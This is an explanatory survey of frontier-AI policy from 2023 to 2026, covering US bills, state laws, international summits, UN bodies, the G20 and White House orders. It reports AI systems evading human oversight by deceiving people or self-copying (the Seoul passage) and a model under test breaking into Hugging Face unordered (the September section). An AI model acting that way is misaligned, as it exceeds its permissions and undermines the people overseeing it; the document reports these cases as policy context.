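| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (April 2024) | Cantwell and Hickenlooper (Democrats), Young and Blackburn (Republicans) | Give the AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law | Lapsed in January 2025 after committee approval |
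| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Romney and Moran (Republicans), Reed and Hassan (Democrats), King (independent) | Create a Commerce Department office to review safeguards against CBRN and cyber risks before release | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Require federal evaluation of the most advanced models before release | Not enacted |

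Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 Senate hearing at which Sam Altman testified, wrote the most demanding of these bills. Their bill would have the Energy Department, which already handles nuclear secrets, evaluate models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over information such as code and model weights on request, and anyone who released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. That would be a serious penalty even for a large company, unlike California's maximum.

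The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also covers loss of control and superintelligence by name. It would have the Energy Department propose options to prevent or manage superintelligence, including possible nationalisation. These provisions are much closer to an existential framing than anything in the state laws. Hawley, a conservative Republican, co-wrote the bill, which shows that the issue does not divide neatly by party.

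Congress has been more willing to protect human control of nuclear weapons. The defence law for 2025 made it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise human control over nuclear launch decisions. But there was still no federal safety law for frontier developers in late November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly appealed for one. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

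Congress has also been unwilling to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Many of the 99 were defending child safety laws or simply the states' right to legislate, not frontier safety laws in particular.

### A federal law built on the state laws

Large developers would prefer one national standard. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes "reverse federalism", in which states try out a common approach and Congress then turns it into federal law. The plan builds on the three state laws, including Illinois's annual audits, and adds requirements to protect model weights and track progress towards recursive self-improvement. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

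OpenAI also wants CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, to evaluate the most capable models before release, once CAISI has enough expert staff. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The proposal still goes well beyond the White House's March 2026 framework, which had no federal testing requirement.

Critics worry that a national standard would become a ceiling as well as a floor. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already argued that SB 53 was too weak to be the federal rule. In October 2026 a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked, and some safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one reaction was "viscerally angry" and that the company promised to revise the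 bill. Whether people worried about catastrophe should accept preemption depends on how strong the federal law is and whether Congress would update it, which it might not do quickly given how long it took to pass a first law.

States are already trying to go further. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that California legislators introduced several new bills on 7 December 2026, including one for an outright moratorium. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers can devote to AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion in a year on frontier AI research and development. They support the bill because it could slow AI development, and they advised one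 of its co-sponsors. A federal law that overrode state rules on frontier risk would probably stop such bills, which gives companies a strong reason to want one.

### Most state AI laws are about other harms

Laws on frontier models are a small part of state action on AI. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted around 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025. Only California's and New York's frontier laws from that year set general duties on catastrophic risk. California's law, SB 53, was one of more than a dozen AI laws the state enacted that year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

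The other subjects ZwillGen (2025) lists include companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly to take a break. Illinois forbids companies to offer AI therapy without a licensed professional. These laws affect many more products than the frontier laws, and legislators can point to people such products have already hurt. OpenAI's plan would leave youth protection to the states.

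The same politicians often work on both kinds of harm. In October 2025, a month after introducing their bill on advanced AI, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another that would ban AI companions for minors.

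## Summits and the United Nations, 2023–2026

Britain held the first global AI summit in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of the most capable models. The fourth, held in New Delhi in February 2026, focused mainly on spreading the benefits of AI. Its declaration was supported by 86 countries, up from 28 at the first summit. The United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI but later voted against the UN's scientific panel. In late 2026 Britain was trying to put loss of control over AI back at the top of the agenda.

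### Bletchley, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, chose frontier AI safety as the summit's subject. In July 2023, Britain had used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the council's first meeting on AI. A week before the summit, Sunak warned in a speech that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet. He probably also saw a chance for Britain, with its strong researchers, to lead on frontier safety while Brussels was busy with product rules and Washington with companies' voluntary promises.

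The summit's subject also determined the guest list. If the danger comes from a few very capable models, the countries and companies that build them have to attend, and the presence of others matters much less. Sunak therefore invited China despite objections from within his own party. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including three countries from Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two from South America (Brazil and Chile). James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, seemed aware that a narrow guest list was a problem. Quartz quotes him as saying that with "just Euro-Atlantic and China" in the discussion, "we would miss stuff".

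The strongest sentence in the declaration begins, "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic phrase for loss of control, but did not mention extinction.

EU negotiators evidently drew on this nonbinding declaration a few weeks later when they negotiated the AI Act, which is binding. The Act's recital on systemic risk repeats the declaration's phrase about issues of control word for word.

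The declaration itself required very little of governments. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to respond with policies that could differ "based on national circumstances".

Amnesty International objected to the Bletchley Declaration's priorities. In *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, it welcomed the references to human rights but feared that they were lip service, because the declaration does not mention governments' existing obligations under human rights law. The text partly supports the objection, since it calls fairness, privacy, bias and similar issues "critically important" but sets an agenda for future work that covers only frontier risk. However, governments in 2023 already had forums for discussing discrimination and privacy but none for frontier models.

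Besides the declaration, the summit's outcomes included a new AI Safety Institute, a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, and safety policies that leading companies had published at the British government's request, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. Governments also agreed to meet again, first at a largely virtual summit co-hosted by South Korea and then in France (Chambers, 2023).

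### Harris and the word "existential"

Vice President Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. She described an elderly man who loses his health plan, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father whom police wrongly jail because of biased facial recognition. In each case, she asked whether the harm was not existential for that person. She wanted governments to address the "full spectrum" of AI risk.

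This was an effective political argument because it let the Biden administration support Sunak's summit without telling civil rights groups at home that their concerns came second. It is less useful as a definition. A wrongful arrest can ruin a life, but the remedies are audits, appeals and better policing, none of which would help much against an engineered pandemic. If "existential" covers both, a government that has only fixed its benefits software can truthfully claim to be working on existential threats.

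Her wider agenda also needed different participants. Britain could discuss self-replicating models with a few laboratories and the governments that host them, but a meeting about wrongful arrests would need police forces, courts and the people they had harmed. The issue also concerns nearly every country.

### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit was smaller and more technical. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, and a day later ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer statement. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

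Ministers used "severe risks" where the Bletchley text had "catastrophic", and they were more precise about what could cause them. Their two main examples were a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model with the ability or "propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They agreed to work on thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards. They also wanted to protect people against the "full spectrum" of AI risks, a phrase Harris had used in London.

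The companies' promises had more effect than the governments' statement. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, with thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. For example, a company might set its threshold at a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If testers found that a new model could do this and no safeguard reliably prevented it, the company's promise would bar it from developing the model further or deploying it.

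The companies set their own thresholds, and nobody could punish a company that broke its promise. Still, the commitments turned a practice of a few laboratories into one the whole industry had publicly accepted. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both later required similar safety frameworks.

Governments also agreed to connect their AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. China was not a member. The members dropped "safety" from the network's name in December 2025 and now call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

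### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's "State of the Science" report became the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Independent experts write it, with advice from a panel nominated by about thirty governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The experts review the evidence but don't recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments with very different laws to support the report.

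The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society, so it covered deepfakes, bias and job losses as well as weapons. It classed loss of control as a malfunction. Experts broadly agreed that the models of the time could not cause loss of control, but disagreed about the coming years. Some considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it not very likely but severe enough to deserve attention.

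The International AI Safety Report is much less alarming than Sunak's speech. Its influence is limited because experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and governments can cite whichever experts support their own position on whether to act. The United States supported the 2025 edition but reportedly declined to back the 2026 edition.

### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and chaired it with India. Safety was one of several themes, along with jobs, culture, AI in the public interest and global governance. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

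About sixty countries and organisations, including China and India, signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It contains no warning of catastrophic harm. In a short passage on safety, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments from Seoul, and promise further work on transparency and on risks to "information integrity". Governments and donors also launched a coalition on AI's environmental impact and Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects with an initial $400 million.

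JD Vance, the American vice president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He promised that American AI would remain the world's best and stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would protect workers. He attacked European regulation of American technology companies and warned other governments against accepting cheap technology from authoritarian states, which most listeners took to mean China. He acknowledged that some safety concerns remained and did not deny catastrophic risks, but argued that governments should concentrate on opportunity.

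The United States then refused to sign. It gave no detailed explanation, but news reports at the time mentioned objections to the language on inclusion, the environment and multilateral governance. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) treats the refusal as part of the campaign against international oversight that Washington took to the G20 eighteen months later.

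Britain also refused to sign the statement. The United States apparently wanted less governance in the text, but a British government spokesperson complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address the "harder questions" about national security.

Many observers suspected that Keir Starmer, by then the British prime minister, refused to sign because he did not want to quarrel with President Trump. Downing Street denied it. The official reason does fit the text, which has almost nothing on security. It also fits Britain's decision three days later to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and have it concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or free speech. But both explanations could be true. If the official reason had been the only one, Britain might well have signed the statement, which was harmless, and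 complained about it afterwards.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that it drew hundreds of thousands of participants and representatives from more than 100 countries, and describes a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

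The declaration begins from a Sanskrit principle meaning welfare and happiness for all. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) quotes its central claim, that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated to European delegations before the summit, already contained the same sentence, so India kept its main message unchanged through the negotiations.

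Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists the declaration's seven pillars, starting with democratic access to AI resources. Others cover economic growth, science, social empowerment and skills. One covers secure and trusted systems, but the argument for it is mainly economic. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) quotes the declaration as calling such systems "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". The 2026 declaration has no sentence on catastrophe like the one in the Bletchley Declaration.

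In New Delhi, companies also promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI, so that governments can see its effects on jobs and skills, and to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings. The second promise could matter more than anything from Seoul to a farmer who asks a chatbot about pesticides in Marathi, but neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

| Summit | Wording on severe harm | Who endorsed the main text | What came out of it |
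|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | British safety institute, scientific report |
| Seoul, 2024 | "severe risks", including models that evade human oversight (ministers' statement) | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU, without China | Company safety frameworks, network of institutes |
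| Paris, 2025 | None | About sixty countries and organisations, including China, without the US and Britain | Public-interest foundation, environmental coalition |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | 86 countries and two organisations at first, including the US, China and Britain | Voluntary programmes for sharing tools and research, company promises on usage data and languages |

Support for the New Delhi text later grew to 91 countries and organisations, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

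The New Delhi statement probably attracted many signatures because it did not require governments to give anything up. Its programmes were voluntary, and Vikaspedia lists respect for national sovereignty among the principles. Washington also wanted other countries to build on American technology, so an agreement to spread AI more widely suited American exporters. The statement's focus on benefits rather than catastrophe explains only part of the difference from Bletchley, which had only 28 countries mainly because Britain invited so few. Nor does it explain why the United States refused the Paris statement but signed the New Delhi one, since neither text warned of catastrophe.

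### What India and other developing countries want

In 2024 an advisory body appointed by the UN secretary-general looked at seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance begun outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, were party to none. A government in the second group has reason to ask first whether it will have any say in an international AI regime.

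Computing power is also scarce in most of these countries. In response, India's national AI programme has used public money to assemble more than 38,000 specialised chips, which it rents to start-ups and researchers for less than a dollar an hour. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 relied mostly on existing law and included "innovation over restraint" as a principle.

Indian leaders do talk about control. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg that month, which Trump boycotted, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a Global Compact on AI. Deccan Herald reports that he said systems affecting life, security or public trust must be auditable and people must keep the final responsibility for decisions. This resembles Harris's position more than Sunak's, because Modi's concern was that people should answer for what AI systems do to other people, which applies to loan applications as much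 as to missiles.

GCSP argues that India and many other countries share the major powers' concern about the worst risks, but judge AI governance by who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. Widening access and reducing risk sometimes conflict. For example, the developer of a model that is extremely good at finding software flaws might give it first to a few dozen large American companies, so that they can repair their systems before criminals get something similar. A security official would call this responsible, but a bank in Lagos that uses the same software would have to wait, and would meanwhile be more exposed than its competitors in New York.

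Poorer countries may care about catastrophe as much as richer ones do. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration, and a pandemic would probably hurt countries with weak health systems the most. But a government that can't test frontier models or restrict their release gains little from agreeing that they are dangerous. Computing power, training and models that work in its languages would help it sooner, so it asks for those.

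### Two resolutions and a panel

All 193 members of the UN General Assembly can vote, and most are developing countries, so in practice a resolution on AI has to address development to win wide support. The American and Chinese governments both understood this in 2024.

The United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote on 21 March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors. It called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in support of sustainable development, and asked countries to stop using systems that could not operate in line with human rights law. On 1 July the Assembly adopted, also without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. It called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a mild version of Beijing's complaint about American export controls. The United States and China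 each co-sponsored the other's resolution.

Both resolutions covered only non-military AI, and neither warned of extinction or loss of control. In the same months, American officials were setting up tests for those dangers at home. The Biden administration evidently raised severe risks with its allies and security agencies, and development and rights at the UN.

That September, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create two new bodies, and in August 2025 the Assembly settled the details:

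- The **Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. No more than two can have the same nationality. They assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI once a year and may not tell governments what to do.
- The **Global Dialogue on AI Governance** lets governments, companies and others discuss policy. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

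The UN panel's work overlaps with Bengio's report, but its subject is wider and its members are chosen differently. Britain started the report to find out how dangerous the most capable models are, so the report mostly needed people who study those models. The panel also has to explain what AI means for a country without data centres, and its members come from every region. No more than two can share a nationality, so the United States and China, which build almost all frontier models, can hold at most four of the forty seats. This makes the panel more representative, but may make it weaker on questions that only people close to the laboratories can answer.

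By then the Trump administration had turned against global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. A week later, in New Delhi, Kratsios repeated that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The next day India announced that the United States had endorsed the summit's declaration.

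The panel is not allowed to make recommendations, so it is hard to see it as centralised control. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what could follow, since the climate treaties grew out of scientific assessments that also avoided prescribing policy. The panel has gone ahead despite the objection. *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News, mentions a recent warning by a UN panel that AI is developing faster than either scientific understanding or government policy.

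### China's proposed organisation

In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi Jinping announced China's own plan, the Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for AI to remain under human control and for every country to have equal rights to develop it. In July 2025, three days after the White House published a plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai.

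Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products with the Global South. The plan Beijing published the same day included risk assessment and safety standards, but much of it was about infrastructure, data, open-source models and training.

The choice of which harm to put first again favours the country that made it. American chip controls worsen exclusion from AI, while free Chinese models reduce it. But free copies of very capable models add to the danger of a model escaping control, because nobody can recall them. Beijing would therefore naturally prefer to host an organisation that treats exclusion as the main danger. Whatever its motives, the offer has value, because a ministry in Dakar with no budget for American software can download a Chinese model today.

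### Chapel Hill, September 2026

The G20, a group of large economies that also includes the EU and the African Union, had mostly treated AI as an economic subject. The Bennett School (2025) traces the G20's AI work to China's 2016 presidency, which included AI in a "New Industrial Revolution". It argues that members deliberately kept AI cooperation separate from their rivalries.

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026 and invited ministers to Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. A White House official told Reuters beforehand that the United States would press members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI. It also opposed requiring governments to approve AI products before release. IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026) compares such a requirement to the American system for approving medicines. Canada wanted to balance innovation with "public trust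 and safety", according to Geo News. Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were among the speakers.

At the G20 Innovation Ministerial, ministers adopted a consensus statement and a set of principles on emerging technologies. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all twenty countries agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes him as describing a "historic moment of unity".

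Under *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), governments should use existing laws where possible, limit new ones to "novel considerations" that existing law cannot handle, and consider what is lost by delaying a useful technology. The last point is sensible, since delaying an AI system that could detect cancers doctors miss would lead to deaths. But the principles do not call for an estimate of the harm from a disaster that a delay might have prevented. The longer ministerial statement (G20, 2026) refers only in general terms to protecting people from risks and does not mention weapons or loss of control. In it, ministers affirmed that consumers "will determine which AI models best meet their needs".

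The United States got less than it asked for. Neither text contains a promise not to create new bodies. Ministers called on members to preserve national sovereignty over technology policy "while allowing for engagement in international discussions", which does not interfere with the UN dialogue. Loss of control is probably among the most novel considerations a regulator will face, so a government could cite the principles in support of a frontier safety law.

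Stan points out that the timing was awkward. That same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyberattacks were the most immediate threat to financial stability.

### Brussels calls for global rules

A week after Chapel Hill, the European Commission called for global rules on AI ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). On 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen returned to the subject in her annual address to the European Parliament. She also conceded that Europe did not need to develop the leading models to benefit from them. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions*, call this a major shift from 2025, when she described European AI as essential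 to the continent's independence.

Her practical proposals were more modest than global rules. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a meeting with the main frontier laboratories on how Europe can support the industry's own efforts to "pace the frontier". It also lists further work with "like-minded partners" on model evaluation, verification and early warning. In European diplomacy, "like-minded" rarely includes China. Testing models with trusted partners is easier because officials can share sensitive results, but rules that left out China would not be global.

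### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. In September 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered to be an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement, according to a Politico report summarised in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). He gave the details to a parliamentary committee on 30 November.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out one principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and four "guardrails" for what he calls the Manchester Compact:

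- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham's main concern is recursive self-improvement. After talking to the AI Security Institute and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, he warned that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him as saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". He has made control the purpose of the agreement, whereas at Bletchley it was one of several concerns.

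The second and third guardrails would be familiar to any company that follows the EU's Code of Practice or will have to comply with Illinois's audit law. The first is much harder to meet, because no laboratory can yet guarantee that a very capable model will do what people want. For now it is a goal for research more than a rule an inspector could enforce.

Britain's latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. But Britain has no frontier AI law. Labour promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but has not yet introduced a bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government now wants an international agreement first,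 despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. One argument for this order is that a British law could do little about a model that stays on a server in California. But seeking an agreement first also means that Burnham will be asking other governments to accept safeguards that British law does not require.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on loss of control but needs the support of both the United States and China. China may be easier to persuade of the principle, because Xi has used almost the same words about human control. Beijing would probably want commitments on access and development in return. Trump was still rejecting global regulation in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Greek news site Enikos, summarising another Politico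 report, also lists pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable as obstacles.

The choice of forum makes this harder. The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a text. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which have serious AI programmes and signed the Bletchley Declaration, are not members. A coalition of willing countries would avoid the American veto but lack authority over most of the laboratories that Burnham is worried about.

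Judging by New Delhi and Chapel Hill, the United States will sign a text that is voluntary and leaves the rules to national governments. Burnham could probably get such a compact. The best reason to think it might still be worth having is what followed the Seoul summit, where companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Sixteen months later, California made such frameworks compulsory for its largest developers.

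## 2026: cyber risk and "super intelligence" in the White House

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation with one bullet point on frontier models. By October, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, was responsible for deciding which models were unusually good at hacking, and a task force under the director of national intelligence was telling companies to report AI systems that exceeded their instructions. President Trump still said he was not worried about extinction, and the companies' promises to the government were still voluntary.

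### Models that find software flaws

Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber changed the discussion in Washington in spring 2026. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mythos made officials think about how quickly AI could find weaknesses across computer networks, and that the release of OpenAI's model added to their concern.

Most software contains mistakes that its makers have not noticed. Someone who finds one may be able to write an exploit, which is code that uses the mistake to break in. This can take a skilled specialist weeks, but a capable model can search many programs at once. Defenders can use the same model to find the mistakes first. They then have to write a fix and install it on every affected machine, including those in a rural hospital with no security staff, while an attacker needs only one unfixed machine.

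Cyber risk also suited the administration, which had told the former AI Safety Institute to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. Researchers can demonstrate cyber risk safely by having a model find a real flaw in real software, but they can't safely run the equivalent test for a pandemic.

The security agencies also wanted to use the models. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum on speeding up the use of AI for national security. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, quotes the memorandum's requirement that the agencies' AI systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A researcher worried about loss of control would ask for the same qualities, but here they matter because they make a system useful to soldiers and intelligence analysts.

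### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about protecting computers. Defence and civilian agencies had 30 days to prioritise the security of their networks. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the flaws were real and help distribute fixes. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities were to get easier access to security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

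The section on frontier models sets up a voluntary review. A company training a model that seems very good at hacking can ask the government whether it is a "covered frontier model". Officials assess the model's abilities with classified tests, and the NSA's director decides, after consulting other agencies, whether it passes the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The company and the government can choose those partners together, and they might include an electricity supplier. The company can decline to take part at any stage.

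The NSA's test avoids the main weakness of a training compute threshold because it measures what a model can do, however little computation went into training it. But it measures only hacking ability, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not qualify if it was mediocre at hacking.

The government has good reasons to classify the tests, since a public version could reveal what it knows about attacks and let developers train their models to get a particular score. But classification means outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible.

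| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | Cyberattacks |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations, until the Commerce Department set other criteria | Results on classified cyber tests |
| Duty on the developer | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results | None |
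| Access before release | Voluntary, through the AI Safety Institute | Voluntary, up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
| Who sets the threshold | Commerce Department | NSA director |

The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. That fairly describes the June order, although Biden's order had also defined dangerous models in terms of national security.

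An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access before a model's public release. According to Defense One, the White House abandoned it two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation. A month is probably enough to run a fixed set of tests, but it leaves less time to investigate strange results. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could be too short to identify the risks, the criteria could be too narrow and important developers might decline to take part. It also points out that a central government collection of information about models and unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for hackers.

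The order relied on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 plans. Trump also told officials to recruit more cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a programme that launched the previous December and had hired ten people by late May.

The order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licences or approval before release. This is a little weaker than the ban on licensing requirements that Defense One reports, because it leaves open whatever powers officials have under other laws. Officials had evidently used some of these powers by early July, since the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Biden's order had contained no power to withdraw a model, so in at least one case the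 administration had gone further than its predecessor, despite rejecting mandatory review in principle.

### September's warnings and Trump's answer

The June order focused on human attackers. For example, it told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Over the following months, companies disclosed break-ins that no person had ordered, including one at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model that was being tested. In the second week of September, people inside the AI laboratories began to warn publicly about a much greater danger.

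Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on the first stage of training models, resigned from Anthropic that week. Constantin quotes Coxon as accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. Coxon also wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable".

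These percentages are personal judgements, because nobody has a reliable way to measure the probability of an unprecedented event. Laboratory staff who thought the danger was negligible also had less reason to speak up that week. But the warnings are harder to dismiss as marketing than those of 2023. Coxon had given up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies, where Hubinger still worked.

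On 10 September, as Trump was leaving Dallas, reporters asked him whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was worried about losing the AI race, which he said would leave the United States in "a very bad position". He put the American lead over China at about a year and said people considered that a lot.

This offhand answer to reporters is weaker evidence than an executive order, but it matches the orders, none of which mentions extinction. Trump's reason for urgency in September was also the same as in his 2025 action plan.

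If the lead really is a year, some of it could be used for caution. A 90-day review would delay a model's release, but the developer could keep training the next model in the meantime, so the review would set progress back by much less than 90 days. The slowdown that laboratory staff were asking for would reduce the lead more directly, so Trump's objection is stronger against that proposal. The objection still assumes that being second is worse than whatever might go wrong in first place, which someone who accepted Hubinger's estimate would find hard to believe.

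### Why the White House says "super intelligence"

Later that month Trump told the UN General Assembly that AI should have a new name. On 29 September he signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Federal agencies must use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt.

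*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump objected to "artificial" because he thought it made the technology sound fake. The White House added that the old name implied the tools merely copied human thinking. Trump had asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc notes that the order mentions no other consultation.

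The new name could easily mislead readers who know the older meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing term of art. Researchers reserve the term for systems far beyond human ability, and many use it in warnings. But the order gives SI the same legal meaning that AI already had in federal law. That definition covers machine-based systems, including ordinary spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people.

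Six days before the order, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that two progressives, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, wanted to ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. They used the word in its usual sense, which is narrower than the White House's use of it for AI in general, including software such as spam filters.

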